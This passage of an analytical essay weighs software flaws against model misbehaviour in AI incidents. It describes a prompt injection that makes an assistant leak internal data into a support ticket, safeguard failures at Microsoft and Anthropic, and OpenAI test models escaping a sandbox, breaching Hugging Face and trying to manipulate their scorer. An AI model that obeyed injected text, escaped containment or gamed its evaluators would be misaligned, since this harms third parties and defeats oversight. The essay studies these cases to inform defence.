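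The first large transfers took four minutes. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours while Binance tried to stop them. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets and promised to repay customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the hack. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes it to vibe coding, which means letting a model write most of a program, because the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. That headline overstates AI's role. The June infection told the attackers whom to target, but Binance had replaced the computer, and anyone installing ordinary software could have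 clicked on the same advertisement. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes another explanation from Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who said that AI is making hacking much easier. He was talking about attackers' own AI, which none of the reported steps depended on.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. He lists the rest as a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and says, "None of it required a model." Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his list matches Binance's account.

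The reports do not explain what the tool was for, what it could reach or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have tricked a model into doing something it should have refused, or used access that the tool already had. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would fit a problem with permissions, but it also rebuilt the wallet system. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that three outside companies are reviewing Binance's security, and their findings may show which explanation is right.

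Until then, it is hard to say how much of the $6.3 billion loss the tool caused, and it would be wrong to count all of it as damage from AI software. The tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others, but they might have found another way to do that. The deployment token mattered at least as much, because it let them start the program that moved the money. The theft is still strong evidence that weak permissions around an internal tool can contribute to an enormous loss.

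### When a model obeys the wrong text

In a test, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a prompt injection through the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for support desks (summarised in Willison, 2025). An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. When an employee uses the assistant on the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's access and puts internal data in the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

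The model mistakenly treated a customer's text as an instruction. As in David C's example of the CV, the surrounding software determined how much harm that mistake could do. The assistant had the employee's access to internal data, although handling one ticket requires very little of it, and nothing stopped that data from going into a ticket that an outsider could open. If the software had limited either the assistant's access or where the data could go, the outsider would have learned much less, even though the model would have made the same mistake.

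Such broad access is only partly a conventional flaw, however. Software normally acts with the permissions of the employee using it, and that would be safe enough here if the model never followed instructions in a ticket. LiteLLM's failed login check, by contrast, would be a flaw even if no model were involved. The Atlassian case therefore counts as both a software problem and a model problem, and anyone adding up the harm from each could count it twice.

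Padilla notes that a model reads tool descriptions and documents as trusted text, then writes inputs that a program executes. He considers this link between language and running code the root cause of several kinds of MCP flaw. On this view, tight permissions reduce the harm without removing the cause, and they also make assistants less useful. An assistant that can read only one ticket, for example, cannot look up how a colleague solved the same problem last month. If models could reliably tell instructions from information, companies could give them far more access.

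The drawback is real, but waiting for such a model is a poor plan. David C argues that models receive commands and data as one sequence, which suggests that training may never remove the risk completely. Developers also have some control over the link that Padilla describes, because they decide which strangers' text goes into the prompt and which tools the model can use afterwards. 이 (2026), a South Korean lawyer who wrote about the Binance theft in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recommends limiting what an assistant can read and where it can send data, rather than relying on an instruction to ignore outsiders. For example, an assistant that summarises documents does not need to see every customer's records.

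These limits also help when the attacker fools a person. Binance's second engineer opened a stranger's file because he believed he was applying for a job. Better training might have made him more suspicious, but Segal thinks people can't reliably spot a fake interview, because running unfamiliar code is a normal part of a real one. Segal advises running such code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the employer's systems, so that an employee's mistake doesn't let an attacker into those systems.

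## What happens when the flaw is in a safeguard or a test environment?

Safeguards and test environments are software, so they can have flaws like any other program. Examples include virtual machines that keep a stranger's code away from an employer's systems, filters that screen requests, monitors that look for misuse, audit logs that record who opened which file, and sandboxes, the isolated environments in which AI companies test their models.

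### Failing open or closed

The effects of failing open and failing closed differ from one safeguard to another:

| Safeguard | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Requests reach the model unchecked | Customers get no answers |
| Permission check on a tool | The tool does whatever the model asks | The model cannot finish its task |
| Audit log | Work continues without a record | Work stops until recording resumes |
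| Network block around a test | The model can reach the internet | Tests that need an outside file stop |

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding assistants. A classifier judges each prompt, and the filter blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer. The paper's reason is that nobody can take back leaked data, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

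That reasoning depends on the numbers. Suppose the filter is down, a fraction *h* of requests is harmful, letting a harmful one through does harm *H*, and blocking a harmless one does harm *c*. Failing closed does less harm when *hH* > (1 − *h*)*c*. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, letting it through has to do more than about 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. A shop's chat window may not meet that condition, but a filter against help with biological weapons easily does. The fraction *h* can also rise during an outage, because once people learn that a filter fails open, anyone with a harmful request has a reason to wait until it breaks or to try to break it.

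Blocking every action can be dangerous when a model controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a gate between a language model and a robot that rejects ordinary actions whenever a check fails or the gate has an error, while a separate policy still permits a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. The paper also warns against unsafe fallbacks, in which a controller carries out the model's raw command because the checking program has crashed. The flaw in LiteLLM's MCP login was similar.

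Customers quickly complain when a safeguard fails closed, but they may not notice when one fails open, because they still get their answers as usual. The safeguard's own statistics may not reveal the fault either. A filter that normally blocks one request in 100,000, on a service that gets 10,000 requests a day, will block an average of 0.7 requests a week. If harmful requests arrive at random, about half of all weeks (e^−0.7) will pass without a block even when the filter is working, so a week without blocks is only weak evidence of a fault. The operator can detect a failure much sooner by regularly sending the filter a harmless test message that it should block.

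### Copilot's email rules and audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An organisation can label an email "confidential" and set a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot's chat from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix worldwide, according to *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026).

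Customers saw this behaviour before Microsoft acknowledged it, so it is well established, but it is less clear that all of it was a bug. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes a notice in which Microsoft says Copilot was "incorrectly" processing the emails. But Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* also quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that labelled content "remains available" to Copilot Chat even where some Office programs exclude it. So for an organisation that had only applied labels, Copilot Chat was behaving as documented, even if that was surprising. Customers who had also set the rule had explicitly told Copilot Chat not to process these emails, so in their case it is fair to call it a bug. Outsiders cannot see the code, so they cannot check why the fault affected those two folders.

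Microsoft also said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the emails were in users' own folders, and it makes the fault much less serious than Asana's, which may have exposed one company's data to another. But a hospital or a law firm may also want such a rule to keep certain text out of an AI system altogether, and the safeguard failed to do that.

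An earlier Copilot fault affected the audit log, which employers use to see who has opened a file. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected log entry. He found the problem by chance while testing a product his company was developing, so he thinks gaps could also arise by chance in ordinary use.

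The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* says that Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August and chose not to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) argues that such a gap undermines the credibility of the whole audit system. The fix does not restore the missing entries, and a missing entry looks the same as a file that nobody opened. For example, a company that had cleared an employee of copying documents that summer would have had no reason to look again unless it had read Korman's article.

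Datadog Security Labs found other gaps in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Before 29 August 2025, someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, or switched off its conversation logging, without creating an audit record of the change. Datadog sells monitoring software, but its report is specific about which actions went unrecorded and until when. Microsoft's engineers told Datadog that they could not reproduce the behaviour, but this does not refute the report, since Anthropic's engineers also failed to reproduce a real fault in Sonnet 4.

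### When a company blames a bug

The word "bug" suggests a small mistake that engineers can quickly fix, but it can also refer to a design choice that turned out badly or to model behavior that the developer failed to prevent.

In April 2025, TechCrunch created ChatGPT accounts registered to minors, including a fictional 13-year-old, and found that the chatbot would write graphic sexual content for them. The chatbot sometimes encouraged these users to ask for more explicit material (TechCrunch, *OpenAI is fixing a 'bug' that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations*, 2025). OpenAI confirmed the results and said its policies forbid such replies to users under 18. A spokesperson quoted by Hypertext said that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that a fix was on its way.

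TechCrunch's test is good evidence of what the chatbot did, and anyone with an account could have repeated it at the time. But OpenAI's statement does not identify the faulty component. If the software had failed to pass on the user's age, or an output filter had stopped running, the cause would be a conventional flaw. If the model had received the user's age and written the material anyway, the cause would be model misbehaviour. The guidelines OpenAI cited come from its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and restricts erotica to narrow contexts such as science and news reporting. A breach could easily come from training. The case shows that children's accounts lacked a protection OpenAI had promised, but it is weak evidence about software flaws.

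xAI gave a similar explanation in July 2025, when it blamed code upstream of the model for offensive posts by its chatbot Grok. "Upstream" code could mean a program that fetched the wrong text. It could also mean a standing instruction that somebody had deliberately written, and in that case the result would depend on how the model responded to it. To separate the two, outsiders would need to run the same model with and without the code in question.

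### Traffic that Anthropic's filters missed

Anthropic itself disclosed the largest known gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Its classifiers, which are meant to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

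The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic could find these conversations later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often not very thoroughly, and the company thinks someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have been hired.

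Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors attacked a model on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world.

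This is reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 marked the conversations that mattered. Anthropic both made the mistake and ran the search. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but has not done so. Still, Anthropic had little to gain by inventing such an embarrassing fault, so its account of the gap is more believable than its estimate of the consequences.

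The gap also undermined Anthropic's first risk report, which it published in February 2026 while the filters were still off for this traffic. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low, and believes that other undiscovered gaps like this one are more likely than it had thought. No test of Claude could have corrected the report, because Claude was working normally and the filters may have worked perfectly on the traffic they received.

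In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get an API key and ran models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the access had been open for several weeks, and the company's own monitoring had not found it.

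### Tests that were not isolated

Companies often test a model's hacking skills with its usual safeguards turned off, to find out the most it can do. The sandbox then has to provide much of the protection. It failed to do so in four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems this way in January 2026, and that Anthropic did not discover it until August. Configuration also mattered in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, which ran with internet access on.

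The misconfiguration would have been a fault whichever model was used. Claude's part is harder to judge, because attacking a computer it had been told was simulated differs from knowingly attacking a real one. A more cautious model might have noticed signs that the targets were real and stopped, so better training could have limited the damage.

The incidents took place in other organisations' test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has also extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents, and is building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These controls also address the type of mistake behind the unfiltered contractor traffic, where the wrong people had a setting meant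 for internal use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in an isolated environment got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and breached the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that a monitor had worked before the breach. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity, and responders traced it to one of the company's own tests. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate again, and it disclosed its part on 21 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May. OpenAI accepts that, with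 hindsight, early signals could have led it to act sooner. The 27 June alert differs from the silent failures at Microsoft and Anthropic because people saw the signal and misjudged it.

Experts disagree about what kind of failure the breach was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls it a "classic containment failure" and says the most useful lessons have little to do with advanced AI. It argues that a company that lets a program write and run its own code should assume the program will use any way out, and should keep it away from real credentials and the internet. SANS adds that blocking ordinary web traffic is not enough. Earlier in 2026, the security company Check Point showed that data could leave a ChatGPT sandbox through another kind of network traffic. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February, and there was no evidence anyone had abused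 it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because in six months the agents will be much more capable and may have the same motives. She was struck that the agents went on trying to understand and manipulate the system that would score them even after they had the answers to their test. A flaw in supporting software can explain how the agents got out, but not this behaviour.

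A full explanation has to include both the software flaw and the model's behavior. The flaw was a conventional one that would have existed with a different model, but a model that accepted failing the test would have had no reason to use it. Another case suggests that repairing the software is not enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had described an unreleased model escaping a sandbox and posting to GitHub only a day before its disclosure. Better training alone is probably not enough either, because in Anthropic's misconfigured tests Claude reached real systems without having to break out of anything.

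The evidence therefore supports calling the breach a failure of both. Like the Atlassian prompt injection, the breach would count towards both harm from software and harm from models. OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards for the test also contributed, and it was neither a bug nor misbehaviour.

Outsiders know more about the break-in than about the models' reasons for it. Soon after the disclosure, SANS advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, and the three researchers later examined OpenAI's evidence, so nobody can now reasonably doubt the breach. But the researchers concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and the volume of material led them to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that agent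 deceived them, but they cannot confirm it. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry would need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data.

A safeguard also hindered the victim's investigation. SANS reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. Its engineers switched to a model with public weights that they could run themselves. A false alarm is more than an inconvenience for people trying to stop a break-in, contrary to PolicyGuard's argument.

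### Independent safeguards and repeated checks

OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully reliable, so a company needs several independent ones to prevent, detect and limit an attack. Their independence matters a great deal. If a filter and a monitor each fail to catch 1% of harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss one request in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both miss a request rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about one in 900. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the logging would also have missed every harmful request that got past the blocking.

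A system diagram may not show that two safeguards can fail from the same cause. For example, a filter and a log can be separate programs, written by different teams, and still read the same setting, run on the same machine or depend on the same login service. An engineer can look for shared causes by switching off each common component on a test system and recording which safeguards stop working.

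OpenAI also concluded that checking a control once is not enough. According to its report, people often open gaps by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and sometimes because an engineer doesn't realise a change affects security. A sandbox that passed inspection in March may have a way out by May, even if nobody has changed the sandbox itself. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously use their own AI agents to attack their systems and test whether the most important protections still work.

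Agents can try far more routes than a person could, so this should find gaps sooner. But if the attacking agent and the model under test come from the same family, they may miss the same routes, and Cotra's team could not rule out that an agent had misled them. A short script avoids that problem. It can try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox every hour and page an engineer if the connection succeeds. It will find only the gaps somebody thought to include, but such a check could have revealed in January that Claude's test was connected to the internet.

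## Do software flaws cause as much harm as model misbehaviour, and are they neglected?

Nobody has measured the harm from software flaws and from model misbehaviour on the same scale. A fair comparison would need a common measure of harm, a rule for deciding what caused each incident, and usage figures, since a service with more users will have more accidents of every kind. It would also have to count frequent small harms separately from rare extreme ones.

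Experts find the severity of harm hard to judge. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with the same instructions read the same reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, though ten incidents is a small sample.

The rule for assigning causes to incidents can by itself determine whether software flaws or model misbehaviour appears to cause more harm. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) assigns one cause to each incident at a Microsoft service, using the first one in the incident summary if several contributed. Under a rule like that, the Hugging Face breach would count as a software failure if the summary began with the flaw in the test environment, and as model misbehaviour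 if it began with the models' attempt to cheat. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assigns such cases to the most prominent category. Both rules leave only one cause on record for a mixed case. Recording every cause without which the harm would not have happened would be more informative, although the shares would then add up to more than 100%.

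Even engineers with full access can struggle to find the cause of a fault. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) built a language-model service on eight rented machines, deliberately caused four kinds of fault and tried 24 automatic diagnosis methods designed for ordinary web services. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best, while the two that relied on tracing requests through the system largely failed.

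Counting exposure is no easier. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs, or one that harms many users of the same model, should count as one incident or many. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a single mistake, affected about 30% of Claude Code's users. Outsiders usually lack the figures to correct for this. OpenAI, for example, reports only aggregate availability across customer tiers, models and types of error.

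A single extreme event can also outweigh all the others combined. A thousand incidents costing $100,000 each total $100 million, and the Binance theft was 63 times that amount. A comparison of money lost in 2026 could therefore depend mostly on how much of that theft the analyst blames on the company's AI tool.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the monitor. Both collections draw mainly on news reports.

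Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor was built to count software flaws. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that recording a cause is optional in the database and that the monitor has no explicit field for it. One of the database's optional classification schemes, Goals, Methods and Failures, sorts incidents by technical cause. But the examples of causes in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) both concern what the model learned: too little training data, and concept drift, in which the world changes after the model is trained. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to all of its records.

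*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Eleven incidents involve agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, and no group covers serving software. Atherton warns against treating the counts as measures of frequency. Many of the political cases come from Kosovo, for instance, because Atherton searched the local press there for older incidents.

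Many of these incidents are not model misbehaviour either. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's records, attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors. Most of the malicious cases are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. If a model clones a voice at a scammer's request, the main problem is the scammer's purpose. The category closest to misbehaviour, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", holds 22% of incidents. Within that category, MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share due to weak capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, though this could be simply because fraud grew faster.

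The databases contain some very serious allegations about models. Atherton's group of 11 chatbot cases includes claims that chatbots reinforced delusions before a suicide attempt and helped to plan violent attacks. Most of these claims are unproven, and it would be hard to show what a chatbot contributed. Still, people have lost money, privacy or working time in the best-documented failures of serving stacks, and these are lesser harms than death or injury.

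Including outages could reverse the count, but the OECD's monitor treats them inconsistently. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) describes a July outage as limited to service unavailability, while OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) calls the loss of access in September a direct harm to users. If every outage counted, software would probably soon account for most incidents. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports 51 days of high disruption at AI services in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. A service had such a day when users reported more than ten times its usual number of problems, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days.

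### What engineers' records count

Studies of production incidents draw on engineers' records instead of news reports. Two of the most detailed are the Microsoft studies by Chen and colleagues and by Ranganathan and colleagues. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers problems reported by people who run or adapt open models themselves. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers systems that combine a model with search, tools and other parts.

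| Study | Sample | How the researchers assigned causes | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents at Microsoft, June 2020 to February 2024; number withheld | Most prominent cause in the record | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, April to June 2025 | Cause that came first in the summary | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
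| Yu and colleagues | 705 user reports on DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, up to April 2025 | Two people labelled each report; a senior author settled disputes | Environment 45.7%, user configuration 25.4% |
| Paul and Nandy | 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies | Boundary between components where the failure began | Retrieval 25.3%, generation 20.7%, tools 19.3%, orchestration 18.7%, integration 16.0% |

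All four studies report high agreement between labellers, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.84. This shows that the labellers applied the categories consistently, but the categories limit how well the studies can test the thesis. Neither Microsoft study has a category for learned model behaviour as a cause. Chen and colleagues include cases in which a model gave low-quality or inappropriate answers to simple prompts, but their categories only allowed them to attribute these to infrastructure, configuration, code, customers or operators. They attribute 14.1% of all their cases to misuse by customers and 12.7% to operators' errors.

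Yu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to reliability has moved from the models to the software around them. This is true of the reports they studied, but those came from the models' GitHub pages, where people go when a program will not run. Of these reports, 61.1% were about crashes. Someone whose chatbot had encouraged a delusion would be unlikely to report it on GitHub.

The Microsoft data also support the view that most serving faults are a nuisance rather than a danger. Timeouts made up about 40% of the engine failures in the 2025 study and roughly a quarter of all its incidents. Invalid output caused by bad configuration made up only about 3%. However, the study covers only severity levels 2 and 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the most critical, so it cannot show how bad the worst cases are.

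In the earlier Microsoft study, slow or failing services and failed deployments made up 85.5% of incidents, and invalid output made up the other 14.5%. The invalid output category includes faults in content filters, which were 3.8% of all incidents. Some of these faults let harmful material through and others blocked harmless requests, but the study has no separate figures for the two. It is still direct evidence that safeguards break in ordinary commercial use often enough to appear among a large provider's severe incidents.

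Paul and Nandy give the most worrying figures on wrong answers, classifying 51% of their incidents as silent degradation, in which a system passed its health checks but produced wrong output. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for turning text into numbers, but the part that processed users' questions still used the old one. The search kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

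These percentages call for some caution because the company incidents came from only a few organisations and one of the paper's examples cannot have happened as described. In that example, a threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript and then failed an equality check, but the standard number types in both languages store those two figures as the same value. Of all the categories in the four studies, the generation category comes closest to counting model misbehaviour. Paul and Nandy say that these failures often begin with bad search results, so even this category mixes software flaws and model misbehaviour.

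### What companies and reporters leave out

AI companies choose which failures to explain publicly. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every incident report on the public status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. OpenAI published a postmortem for 29 of 365 incidents, Anthropic for 2 of 141 and Character.AI for 2 of 36. Many of these incidents were minor and hardly needed a postmortem. But OpenAI rated 46 of its own incidents as critical, so at least 17 critical incidents had no published postmortem. The companies may disclose more now, as Anthropic's long reports of 2025 and 2026 suggest, but they still decide what to include.

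Public databases can't fill this gap. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which analysed 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, says its data are not a census of the repairs companies make in private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says outsiders often need more than public information to identify a cause precisely. Reporters and users usually cannot tell a serving fault from a model's own mistake, so public records may attribute a software fault to the model.

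Strange model behaviour is also more newsworthy than a broken queue, which probably leads the press to overstate misbehaviour relative to software faults, although none of these studies measures by how much. Security companies have the opposite incentive, to overstate software faults. The two biases do not cancel out predictably, because one affects news reports and the other security research.

### Who neglects serving software?

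Some groups do pay attention to flaws in serving software. Companies such as Wiz, Oligo and Sysdig look for them, the developers of open engines repair them, and CISA gives US agencies deadlines for installing some of the fixes. Microsoft's engineers study their own incidents, and in the 2025 study automatic monitors caught about 74% of the incidents before customers reported them.

However, the tools are less mature than those for ordinary cloud services. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms were also more common, making up 11.0% of monitor reports in generative-AI services and 3.8% in others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may disappear as they mature.

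There is better evidence of neglect within AI safety evaluation. Zhao and colleagues name five benchmarks that treat the inference engine as stable, including HELM, which compares models' abilities, and JailbreakBench, which tests their resistance to jailbreaks. This is reasonable for comparing two models, since a benchmark has to hold some things constant, but it is a mistake for a company to use the score as evidence that a running service is safe. A system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model, is similarly limited because it describes the model around the time of release and cannot cover a routing change made three months later.

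Anthropic overlooked the unfiltered contractor traffic in the first of its two 2026 risk reports but described it at length in the second, which shows both the neglect and an attempt to correct it. OpenAI likewise turned to ordinary security controls after the Hugging Face breach. Both companies are among the largest developers and were responding to embarrassing incidents, so their documents do not show how much attention serving software gets elsewhere.

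Incident-reporting laws differ in how well they cover software flaws. California's SB 53, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A leak of 300 million private messages would not qualify on its own, nor would a filter that was off for a year without known harm. New York has adopted the same definition. The EU's AI Act instead covers any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads to specified serious harms, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Both software faults and model behaviour can qualify under that wording, and the European Commission's draft report form has a field for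 software versions.

### The case for the thesis, and objections to it

Zhao and colleagues argue that the serving layer has become a security boundary in its own right, because one customer's request can affect another's there. Their experiments with GRIEF give good reason to test engines under realistic loads. They also say that many of the most concerning failures come from the serving layer, but they did not compare the harm from the flaws they found with the harm from any model failure.

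Safety engineers such as Heidy Khlaaf argue more broadly that AI safety work overlooks established methods of system assurance. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants start with the accidents they want to prevent and work back to every component that could contribute, including software, sensors and people. By that standard, testing the model alone covers only one component of the system. The argument holds even if software flaws cause less harm than model misbehaviour, just as aircraft designers have to examine the landing gear even if engines cause more crashes.

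The most practical objection is that engineers can patch a bug once they have found it, whereas no one can remove a bad tendency from a trained model with the same certainty. Many of Microsoft's incidents were easy to end. Staff took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of the incidents in the 2025 study, and 19.7% of services in the earlier study recovered by themselves. But a patch helps only after someone has found the bug and installed the fix. Anthropic's filters missed the contractors' traffic for about eleven months, and attackers were still exploiting the Ray flaw nine months after its fix came out.

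Bugs also have no aims. A broken cache corrupts whichever reply happens to meet the right conditions, whereas a model with harmful aims could behave well during tests and choose when to cause harm. Accidents at Anthropic or OpenAI are therefore a poor guide to the danger from a scheming model. The difference matters less for vulnerabilities, because an attacker has aims and can choose when to exploit a flaw. In the Hugging Face case, the attackers were models. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, they exploited two flaws in the site's system for processing datasets, then used stolen service credentials to move between its machines. Carelessly written software is more dangerous than it was in 2020 if a model can search it for flaws to exploit.

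Another objection is that most software faults cause outages or loss of privacy, while the worst feared harms, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of human control, require a very capable model. The incident data support the claim about software faults. Outages can be serious in some settings (Scheinert and colleagues mention medicine, power grids and defence), but a typical timeout harms nobody. The usual reply is that software flaws make the worst harms possible by exposing model weights or disabling safeguards.

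Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a fraction *p* of malicious attempts, and its safeguards fail to stop that help in a fraction *q* of cases. If the two are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability *pq*. With *p* at one in 100 and *q* at one in 1,000, that is one in 100,000. A bug that switches the safeguards off raises *q* to 1 and makes success a thousand times more likely. Halving *p* through better training prevents as much harm as halving *q* through better software. For harms of this kind, it therefore makes more sense for a company to compare what it costs to reduce each cause than to ask which cause is bigger.

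But extreme harm from AI requires a capable model, while it might not require a software flaw. If a model knows nothing useful about weapons, *p* is close to zero, and a broken filter or stolen weights would add almost no danger of this kind. A capable model with harmful aims might not need a bug, because it could misuse access that its owner had deliberately granted. Software flaws can still raise the probability of extreme harm a great deal, which is enough for the weaker form of the thesis.

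There is much less support for the strong claim that software flaws cause as much harm as model misbehaviour. Software faults are almost certainly more common than harmful model behaviour if every outage counts, and they have caused the larger known exposures of private data. Reports of death and serious injury are linked more to models, or to people who misuse them. Nobody has a defensible way to add these harms together, and any total that included the chance of a future catastrophe would depend mostly on that chance.

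### Who gains when AI finds vulnerabilities?

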